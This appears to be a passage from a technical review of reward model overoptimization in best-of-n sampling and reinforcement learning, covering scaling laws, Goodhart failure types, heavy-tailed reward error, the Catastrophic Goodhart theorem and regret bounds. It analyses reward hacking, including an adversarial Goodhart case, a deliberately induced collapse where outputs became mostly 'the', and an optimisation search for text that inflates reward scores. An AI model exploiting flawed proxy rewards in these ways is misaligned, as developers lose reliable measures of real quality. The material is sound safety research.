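| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Four samples give 64% of the best attainable gain. Between n = 64 and n = 1,000 the gold reward stays within 5% of its maximum, so going several times past the peak at n = 147 mostly wastes computation. The gain would not vanish until n reached about 24 million. Overshooting does much more harm with a worse reward model. If β is 0.5 instead, the peak moves to n = 6 and is half as high. The gain is gone by n = 147, and at n = 1,000 the answers are half a standard deviation worse than the base policy's.

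Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying several on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new points well. This is better evidence than a close fit to the original data, because they chose the shape of the curve before seeing the new points.

The KL values on these curves all come from the formula log n − (n−1)/n, so they may be well above the true divergence for prompts with answers as short as "A sponge". Because the formula depends only on n, the law still works as a relation between n and gold reward, but it is less reliable as a relation between the true KL and gold reward.

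The proxy reward was harder to describe. It looks almost linear in d, but it bends slightly, and a linear fit did poorly. The fits also consistently underestimated the proxy reward at high KL. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward required a different formula, one with a logarithm.

### Larger reward models, more comparisons and larger policies

Both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. β fell, so larger reward models gave curves with higher peaks. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a given reward model size. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which had barely beaten chance on the validation comparisons and didn't follow the trend.

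More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and using them to select samples gained little. The number of distinct comparisons mattered more than the number of training steps. Random guessing would give a validation loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

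"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that, contrary to expectation, larger reward models did not need less data to cross the threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the paper warns that it may be an artefact of the setup. The paper also reports weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under best-of-n, whether they reached that loss through a larger network or more data.

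"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared base policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both against a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect a larger policy to find more of the reward model's weaknesses. A second comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy looked similar. If the pattern holds, a developer could keep the same n after moving to a larger base policy, though two policy sizes are limited evidence.

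### How much preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT, studies that question with newer and larger models. The gold model is Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The base policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all.

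Aouad and colleagues trained ten proxies of each kind on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and used the pooled estimator to trace gold reward up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each proxy they recorded the highest point of the gold curve. Writing M for the number of comparisons, they found that the peak gain closely follows

$$a+b\sqrt{\log M}.$$

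For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the √log M curve, where M is the number of preference comparisons, explains 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. Growth in proportion to √M explains 80%, and in proportion to M, 57%. Preference data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by just 40%.

The evidence for the square root of the logarithm specifically is less clear. Plain log M explains 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and it fits slightly better than √log M when the labels are noisy. The two functions are nearly linear in each other over this range, so ten points can hardly distinguish them. The square root does fit better for the larger proxies when they are trained on noiseless labels. The trend held under noise strong enough to reverse a third of the labels, and when the tilted policy replaced best-of-n.

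The number of comparisons, M, increases along with the number of prompts. Each dataset has 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. The variety of prompts may therefore account for much of the improvement that the fit attributes to M.

#### Why the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K)

The square root of the logarithm came from a theorem. In the model behind it, every possible response has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. A policy may use M comparisons, which someone chose without knowing the prompt, and may move at most K nats from the base policy. However cleverly it uses them, its expected gain over the base policy is at most

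$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The limit in terms of K has a short proof, given here for a single prompt. Let μ be the base policy's average gold reward, and let Δ be the gain of some other policy π whose KL divergence from the base policy is K. Pick any t > 0 and reweight the base policy by $e^{t(r-\mu)}$, where r is the gold reward. For normally distributed rewards, the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Call the reweighted policy q. Since KL divergence is never negative,

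$$0\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)\;=\;K-t\Delta+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\Delta\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(2K)/2 and the sum is σ√(2K).

The reward model doesn't appear in the proof, so the limit applies to best-of-n with any scorer. At n = 64 it allows a gain of 2.52 standard deviations. This is close to what a perfect reward model would achieve, which is about 2.34, the expected maximum of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution. The limit also implies that α in the fitted law can't be larger than √2 if σ = 1.

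The same argument works with the sign of the reward reversed, so under the normal assumption average gold reward can't *fall* by more than σ√(2K) either. Even a reward model that ranks everything backwards lowers it by at most 2.52 standard deviations at n = 64. The proof only requires the average of $e^{t(r-\mu)}$ to be no larger than it would be for a normal distribution. A base policy that very occasionally produces a disastrous answer can violate that condition in the downward direction, and then the limit on the fall no longer holds.

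#### What the theorem says about n

The limit in terms of M has a simpler explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other responses, so a policy gains nothing on average by choosing one of those. Its gain is therefore at most the largest of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)).

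Raising the divergence budget K far above log(pM) can't increase the reward any further, so Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K to about log(pM). Since K is close to log n − 1, this means making n proportional to pM, the number of relevant comparisons. A developer who collects ten times as much data could then justify ten times as many samples per prompt.

This recommendation is hard to turn into a value of n, partly because nobody has measured p for a real system. The theorem also leaves a gap between the limit that no policy can beat and what has been shown to be achievable. The construction used to show achievability compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which supports a budget of about log(p√(2M)), roughly half as many nats as the limit. Because n depends exponentially on K, the two ends of the gap correspond to roughly 2,000 and 1.6 million samples when M = 300,000 and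 every response is relevant. The fits also don't test the recommendation directly, because they concern the height of the peak rather than the n at which it occurs.

The theorem describes the best possible use of the data, where the attainable gain levels off once K passes log(pM). Selection with a real reward model past that point can do worse and produce a falling curve like the one Gao and colleagues measured.

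The fit was good even though gold rewards in the experiment were not exactly normally distributed. In plots for four prompts, all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

### What a synthetic gold reward can hide

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a synthetic gold reward leaves out part of the problem. Their curves measure how a proxy departs from the labels it learned from, but those labels can also depart from what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold reward based on the same feedback would give the hand a high score.

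The riddle is a small example of this. The obvious answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole sentence higher, at 0.55 against 0.48. The answer therefore improved from n = 10 to n = 30,000 by the gold model's scores, though most people would probably say it got worse.

The proxy and gold models may also share errors. Suppose both score long answers too highly, as the summarization reward model of Stiennon and colleagues did. Best-of-n will then pick longer answers, both curves will rise, and the result will look like a success. Only errors the two models don't share show up as overoptimization, so a synthetic curve can make a reward model look safer than it is. Gao and colleagues list correlated errors as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. This seems a particular concern for their experiment because the two models had the same architecture and similar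 pretraining. Aouad and colleagues used proxy and gold models from different families, which should help somewhat, but they also leave a test with human preferences to future work.

### Curves with people or known answers as the judge

Human-judged curves are older than the synthetic ones but much sparser. When Stiennon and colleagues compared scoring rules in 2020, human preference peaked at a smaller n and a substantially lower level with the word-overlap metric ROUGE than with any of the learned reward models. ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the initial models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on summaries from the improved models. A scoring rule can thus stop being useful as the answers get better, and measuring its accuracy only at the start won't detect this.

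A recent study with human ratings supports the beginning of the parabola. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They generated no new text. Instead they gave more weight to the items with higher proxy scores, as the tilted policy does, and tracked the average human rating. For small K they prove that the gain is approximately

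$$A\sqrt{K}+BK,\qquad A=\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the human ratings and ρ their correlation with the proxy. This is the law of Gao and colleagues with α = A and β = −B, and it gives α a concrete meaning. With a perfect correlation the first term equals the ceiling σ√(2K), and with a correlation of 0.5 it is half as large.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the other 70%. On a set of rated summaries, the average gain at K = 0.10 was 0.215 rating points. The two-term prediction was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 for the square-root term alone. On translations, adding the second term also reduced the error, by about a third.

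However, the largest K in the main tests was 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 already reaches about 0.19. The researchers also computed the divergence for 2,101 best-of-n cases, with n from 2 to 64, and only four fell within the range they had tested. The study therefore supports the initial slope and first slight bend with people as the judges, but it does not show whether human ratings eventually fall. Choi and colleagues also warn that a negative B means the gain is slowing and does not predict a collapse.

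For larger n, the best recent evidence comes from questions with checkable answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming), using a public collection with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top eighth of responses by proxy score were correct at least as often as an average response to the same prompt. The six exceptions were all on the programming task.

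Only one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, clearly showed the rise and fall of the parabola. The accuracy of the programs it selected peaked at n = 2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell from the first extra sample. By n = 32 it had fallen 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron-340B has 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent this decline. The law of Gao and colleagues, with a positive α, can't describe a curve that declines from the start.

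Language models that act as judges also misjudge programs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports best-of-16 results on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, using unit tests to determine which programs work. The judges' assessment of the winning programs exceeded the test results by 0.38 for one 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.52 for a 12-billion-parameter one. With two other families of judges, changing one word in the instructions from strict to lenient turned excessive rejection into strong inflation, although the programs and test results stayed the same. A high proxy score for the winner is therefore poor evidence that it is good.

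The curves for the 65 combinations stop at n = 32, or 2.5 nats, so some that were still rising may turn down at larger n. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically reliable decline up to n = 256, about 4.5 nats.

The researchers then gave the reward models the answers without the questions. On the harder set of problems, accuracy with one of the models, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. When the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat format, the reliable decline disappeared. This is evidence that the missing question alone didn't cause the drop, and they suspect that the change of format contributed.

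## Why gold reward stops rising and can fall

The measured gold reward curves rise, flatten and sometimes fall, and several faults in a reward model could produce that pattern. Gao and colleagues sort these faults into David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional (the proxy contains noise), extremal (the proxy fails on unusual outputs), causal (the proxy rewards something that merely accompanies quality) and adversarial (the policy manipulates the proxy). These faults would produce different curves, so a curve's shape gives some evidence about its cause.

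### Independent noise slows the rise

Let X be a response's gold reward and Z an error that is independent of it, and let the proxy reward be X + Z. Suppose both are normally distributed over the base policy's responses. Among responses with the same proxy reward, the average gold reward then lies on a straight line with slope Cov(X, X+Z)/Var(X+Z). Because Z is independent of X, the covariance is just Var(X), so

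$$\text{gold gain}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\times\text{proxy gain},$$

where both gains are relative to the base policy's average. Best-of-n looks only at the proxy reward, so the formula holds for its winner too.

If quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of the proxy gain is real. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. The proxy reward's standard deviation is √2 times that of quality, so at n = 1,000 the proxy gain is about 4.6 standard deviations of quality and the gold gain is about 2.3.

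| Samples n | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The gap between proxy and gold reward widens as n grows, but gold reward never falls. Even if the noise has nine times the variance of the quality, the gain in gold reward at n = 1,000 is about 1.0 and rising.

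If a reward model's error is normal and independent of quality, average quality can't fall as the proxy score rises, even if quality itself isn't normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that the slope of average quality against proxy score then equals the variance of quality among responses with that score, divided by the variance of the error. The slope can't be negative because variances can't be. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, and conclude that the noise in their reward models has some other distribution or that another fault is responsible.

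### Failure on outputs unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues illustrate extremal failure with answer length. Suppose longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data. The reward model learns to reward length, and selection then favours answers longer than any in that data, even though extra length no longer helps at that point. They mention that in other experiments their optimized policies produced very long answers when a short one would have been better.

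A made-up case shows how this can make gold reward rise and then fall. Suppose the lengths of the base policy's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Let t be an answer's length in standard deviations above the mean, and let its quality be t − t²/4, which peaks at 300 words. Only 2.3% of answers are longer than that, so a reward model could easily learn that longer is always better. Best-of-n then returns the longest answer. Its average gain in quality over the base policy is 1.11 at n = 10, peaks at about 1.19 around n = 35 and drops to 0.83 at n = 1,000, where the typical winner has 362 words. At n = 1,000,000, its answers are on average 0.8 worse than the base policy's.

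This curve is close to the parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted. The winner's average t is about 1.3 times the square root of the KL divergence throughout this range, so the two terms of the quality formula become the α and β terms of the parabola.

Gao and colleagues expect extremal failure to account for most of the β term and for the fall in gold reward, partly because well-behaved noise can't make the curve turn down. The steady decrease in β as reward models grow also fits this view, if larger models score unfamiliar outputs more accurately. However, they did not check which high-scoring responses were unlike the training data, so this remains an interpretation of the curve.

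Causal failure also involves a misleading feature, such as length, but here the feature misleads at every length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, length predicts quality without causing it. Selecting for length then yields some answers that are long without being informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like noise in their curves, with gold reward rising less than proxy reward.

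Adversarial failure would require the policy to actively manipulate the reward model, for instance by writing text designed to exploit its weaknesses. Gao and colleagues judged their GPT-3-family models too weak for this, so their curves provide no evidence about it. They warn that the scaling laws may not hold for more capable systems.

### Light and heavy tails

Noise can make gold reward fall if its extreme values are common enough. Write F̄(x) for the probability that the error exceeds x. The error is heavy-tailed if

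$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\bar F(x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0,$$

which means that F̄ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³ draws. Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed example, exceeds 10 about once in 1,000 draws and 20 about once in 7,000.

Suppose quality is standard normal and a response gets a proxy score of 20. It might have a quality of 0, the average, and an error of 20, or a quality of 3 and an error of 17. A quality of 3 is about 90 times less likely than a quality of 0, so the second explanation is more likely only if an error of 17 is more than 90 times as likely as an error of 20.

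| Error distribution | How many times likelier an error of 17 is than one of 20 | Better explanation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 10²⁴ | high quality |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 20 | average quality, but high quality is less rare than usual |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.9 | average quality |

The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so its factor stays at 20 however high the score. The factor for Student's t approaches 1 as scores rise. An extreme score then provides almost no information about quality, and the top-scoring sample among many wins because of its error.

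Gui, Shao and colleagues prove the corresponding limits when the error is independent of quality and quality has a finite range. For example, suppose the base policy answers a question correctly half the time, and the proxy score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus error. As n grows, best-of-n accuracy approaches 100% with normal error, 73% with Laplace error of scale 1, and 50% with Student's t error. With Student's t error, which is heavy-tailed, accuracy rises at first and then falls back toward 50%.

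Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result without requiring quality to have a finite range. They consider all responses with a proxy score above some threshold, and let the threshold rise. The average quality of those responses returns to the base level if three conditions hold:

- quality has a finite mean and is independent of the error;
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed;
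- the probability of extreme quality shrinks faster than that of extreme error, by a factor of more than the threshold itself.

The theorem is about thresholds, but it also applies to best-of-n when scores don't tie. Given the second-highest score, the selected response is a random base-policy response that scored above it. Best-of-n therefore works like a threshold filter with the second-highest score as the threshold, which rises as n grows.

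Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. In most of the simulations, quality had four times the variance of the error, so with normal error 80% of the proxy gain would be an actual gain in quality. Quality kept rising with n when the error was normal. In five of the six cases with log-normal or Student's t error, quality began to fall around n = 100 or n = 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With error from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that its mean is infinite, selection barely improved quality at any n.

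A high correlation between proxy and gold reward can delay the fall without preventing it. Gui, Shao and colleagues found the same in simulations with n up to 512. When the error followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, gold reward fell at all six correlations they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, gold reward was still rising at n = 512, although theory predicts that it eventually returns to the base level in that case too.

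### The Catastrophic Goodhart theorem

Heavy tails cause a more severe problem for methods that limit only the KL divergence, such as KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy π with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{proxy reward}]>M\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})<\varepsilon .$$

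The proof constructs such a policy.

1. Set the base policy's average proxy reward to zero, and choose a desired gain c and a much larger threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Scale down all other responses to compensate.
3. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of responses now score more than t.
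4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/F̄(t)), where F̄(t) is now the probability of a proxy score above t. For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose F̄(t) is t⁻³ at high scores. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the policy raises the probability of responses scoring above t from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This raises the proxy reward by at least about 10, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with F̄(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the divergence at t = 10,000 would be about 10 nats, and raising t wouldn't reduce it.

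If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy can't have improved much. For normally distributed gold reward, the earlier limit of σ√(2K) caps the gain at 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats, so almost all of the proxy gain must be error. This holds even if error and quality are not independent, but it assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is normally true when a reward model scores complete responses.

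The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that when the KL penalty is weak, reward and KL divergence are more likely to both become large. An earlier blog version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, notes that these policies behave like the base policy almost all the time, which makes the problem hard to see in samples. A reader objected that rewards large enough to affect training would stand out as outliers, and the post now calls detection difficult instead of impossible.

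Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced the effect. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the proxy reward passed a billion and the responses were mostly "the". The training method automatically adjusted its KL penalty to target a fixed divergence, but this did not prevent the collapse. Kwa and colleagues add that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

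Best-of-n can't produce the policy in the proof, because it can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) supports this with a bound on the proxy reward. If the chance of a score above x falls roughly as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, as it does for some heavy-tailed rewards, the selected response's proxy reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), so it can't be huge when the KL divergence is tiny. This bound applies only to the proxy reward, and quality can still return to the base level at large n.

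Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward, the usual remedy for heavy-tailed rewards, prevents the catastrophic case in reinforcement learning. A developer could obtain one by mapping every score into the range from 0 to 1. This doesn't help best-of-n if the mapping preserves the order of the scores, because best-of-n then selects the same responses as before.

### What measurements of reward models have found

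Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia-based model's scores were close to normally distributed, as were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. However, random tokens are a poor model of what a chat system produces.

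Since random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring text with a method from research on jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training). After 1,000 steps, the best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Making it appear 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence from that model and raise the average score by only about 0.02, so it is useless for building the policy in the theorem.

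These results are consistent with light tails, as Kwa and colleagues conclude. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and it measured total scores, which are only indirect evidence about the error. Both reward models were fairly small and date from 2024 or earlier. Kwa and colleagues expect heavier tails where rewards come from real-world outcomes. The blog post gives the example of an agent rewarded for wealth, which is heavy-tailed.

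Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, later estimated the tail for each of 500 prompts from 1,024 scored responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found, because Hsu, Lei and Chen use "heavy" differently. They first scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. This is nearly the opposite of the other meaning, in which a heavy tail produces rare, enormous scores.

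The proxy curves of Gao and colleagues also suggest that the error is light-tailed, because the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. From n = 1,000 to n = 60,000, that square root rises by a factor of 1.3, as does the expected maximum of n normally distributed scores. If the error had followed a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the top score would have almost quadrupled. Kwa and colleagues mention heavy-tailed error in OpenAI's reward models as a possible explanation for the fall in gold reward, but the proxy curves make that unlikely.

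### Errors that depend on quality

If the tails are light, independent error can't explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on quality, so that the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad. This fits well with extremal failure, as in the length example, where the reward model overrates very long answers that are worse than average.

Error can depend on quality without biasing the scores. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get no error. The proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, and its error is light-tailed. Yet nearly all of the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so the average quality of the selected responses returns to zero as selection becomes stricter.

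Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a simple version for questions with known answers. Scores of correct responses are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and scores of incorrect ones are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. For large n, the highest score in each group is approximately its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the two maxima meet at about

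$$n^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Best-of-n mostly picks correct answers when n is well below this crossover and incorrect ones when n is far above it. The crossover is very sensitive to the difference in spread. With μ_c − μ_w = 1 and σ_c = 1, it comes at about n = 5 × 10²¹ if σ_w is 1.1, 3,000 if σ_w is 1.25, and 7 if σ_w is 1.5. The formula is an approximation for large n, so the estimate of 7 is rough.

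Real reward models often show this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, covering mathematics and programming tasks. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance. One of the six, a Skywork model with 4 billion parameters, was largely an exception. Even 10,000 samples include few extreme scores, so it is still an assumption that the normal distribution holds there.

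The model also implies that going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when a correct response is more likely than not to outscore an incorrect one. With more samples, accuracy depends increasingly on extreme scores, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

### Losing the gain and doing harm

If gold reward falls back to the base level, the extra computation is wasted, but the answers are no worse on average than a single sample. When the reward model's error is independent of quality, best-of-n can't fall below the base policy's average quality for any n, however heavy the error's tails are, because better responses are at least as likely to be selected as worse ones. Improving a response without changing its error raises its score, which can't reduce its chance of being selected.

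An average gold reward below the base level therefore suggests that the error depends on quality. Three reward models in the programming tests of Gui, Shao and colleagues meet this condition, since accuracy with them fell from the first extra sample. One of the three is listed as Starling-7B, apparently the same reward model whose scores on chat text looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, so light tails on chat text did not prevent the decline on programs. Across all 65 combinations of task and reward model, a measure of the spread of the top scores predicted no better than chance where a smaller n would help.

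Best-of-n can do severe harm when the reward model's error depends on response quality. In the model of Yano and colleagues, if the reward scores of incorrect responses have the larger spread, accuracy falls towards zero as n grows, even if the base policy is right 90% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a more general version for normally distributed error whose spread depends on quality. The selected response's quality approaches the level with the largest spread, which can be the worst level the base policy produces. In their simulations with the largest spread at the lowest quality, quality clearly fell in four of six cases, by up to 1.9 standard deviations. In one failing case, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

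On the real data, however, pairwise accuracy was about as good as their measure of quality among the top-scoring responses at predicting where a smaller n would help. A reward model could fail only at the extremes, but most of the failures they found also showed up in ordinary ranking tests.

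## How many samples to draw, and rules that soften the selection

With a flawed reward model, best-of-n can work best at some intermediate n. Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time. The reward model ranks correct answers above wrong ones, except for some wrong answers, making up 0.1% of draws, that it ranks above everything else. Best-of-n is correct when the n draws include a correct answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.949ⁿ. This probability rises from 5% at n = 1 to 40% at n = 10, peaks at 91% at n = 77, and falls to 37% at n = 1,000.

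Drawing more samples makes it more likely that they include a good response, but also that they include one the reward model overrates. The best n depends on how common each kind is. Operators seldom know these frequencies, which vary between prompts.

### Regret and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this trade-off through regret, which is the average gold reward of some good comparison policy π* minus that of the method under study:

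$$\text{regret}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[r(x,y)],$$

where r is the gold reward and π̂ is the method's output distribution. If π* always answers correctly, best-of-77 in the example has a regret of 0.09. Hsu and colleagues take π* to be the best policy possible. Huang and colleagues allow any π*, which is more informative when the base policy almost never produces the very best responses.

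Selection can only compete with π* if the base policy produces the responses that π* would choose. Huang and colleagues measure this coverage by the average density ratio of π* to the base policy:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A larger C means worse coverage. If π* keeps only the base policy's correct answers, and these make up 5% of its output, every ratio is 20 and so is C. Uniform coverage is a stricter measure that uses the largest ratio instead of the average, and the largest can be much higher. For example, if π* returns one answer with base probability 0.5 in 99.9% of cases, and another with base probability one in a million in the other 0.1%, the average ratio is about 3 but the largest is 1,000.

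### What a small average error guarantees

Huang and colleagues assume that the reward model is accurate on typical responses. Its mean squared error, averaged over the base policy's output, is

$$\eta^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y))^2\big],$$

where r̂ is the proxy reward. Both rewards lie between 0 and a fixed maximum R, so the heavy-tailed errors of the previous section are outside the theory.

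A reward model with a small average error over the base policy can still have large errors on rare responses, which selection makes more common. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the model's average absolute error under any policy π to √(C(π)·η²), where η² is its mean squared error under the base policy and C(π) is the average, under π, of the density ratio of π to the base policy. For best-of-n with no ties, C(π) is n²/(2n−1), or about n/2, so the average error can grow like η√n. The error comes close to this bound when it is all in the top 1/n of responses by proxy score, because best-of-n then returns one of those responses about 63% of the time.

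The other source of regret is missing good responses. If the average ratio is C, π* gives a total probability of at most C/n to responses whose ratio is above n, and these are the ones that n samples will probably miss. Up to constant factors, the full bound is

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{R\,C\log(R/\eta)}{n}+\eta\sqrt{n},$$

provided n is at least a constant multiple of C log(R/η). The first term falls with n and the second rises. They balance when n is roughly (RC/η)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and regret is then proportional to η^(2/3). A reward model with one eighth of the error would justify four times as many samples.

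Huang and colleagues prove that no rule based on sampled responses, their scores and their base-policy probabilities can guarantee a regret below ¼√(Cη²), which is proportional to η. They also prove that best-of-n can't match this in general, because for every n there is a problem with good average coverage on which its regret is at least about η^(2/3). With η = 0.001 and constants ignored, best-of-n's regret on such a problem is at least about 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the best possible method.

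This worst-case result does not hold under uniform coverage, where the density ratio of π* to the base policy never exceeds some limit. The chance of missing π*'s responses then shrinks exponentially as n grows, and a well-chosen n gives a regret proportional to η, apart from a logarithmic factor. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition when π* is the base policy restricted to correct answers.

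### The chi-squared rule

In best-of-n, the number n controls both how widely the method searches and how strongly it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy that maximises average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which they define as ½(C(π) − 1). The penalty therefore acts on the same C(π) that limits the damage from reward-model error. The solution is

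$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\cdot\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses scoring below λ get nothing, and above it the density ratio rises in a straight line with the score. No ratio can exceed roughly R/β, however many samples the operator draws.

The algorithm works in three steps:

1. Draw n responses, score them and find the λ for which their average weight, max{(r̂ − λ)/β, 0}, is 1.
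2. Go through the responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
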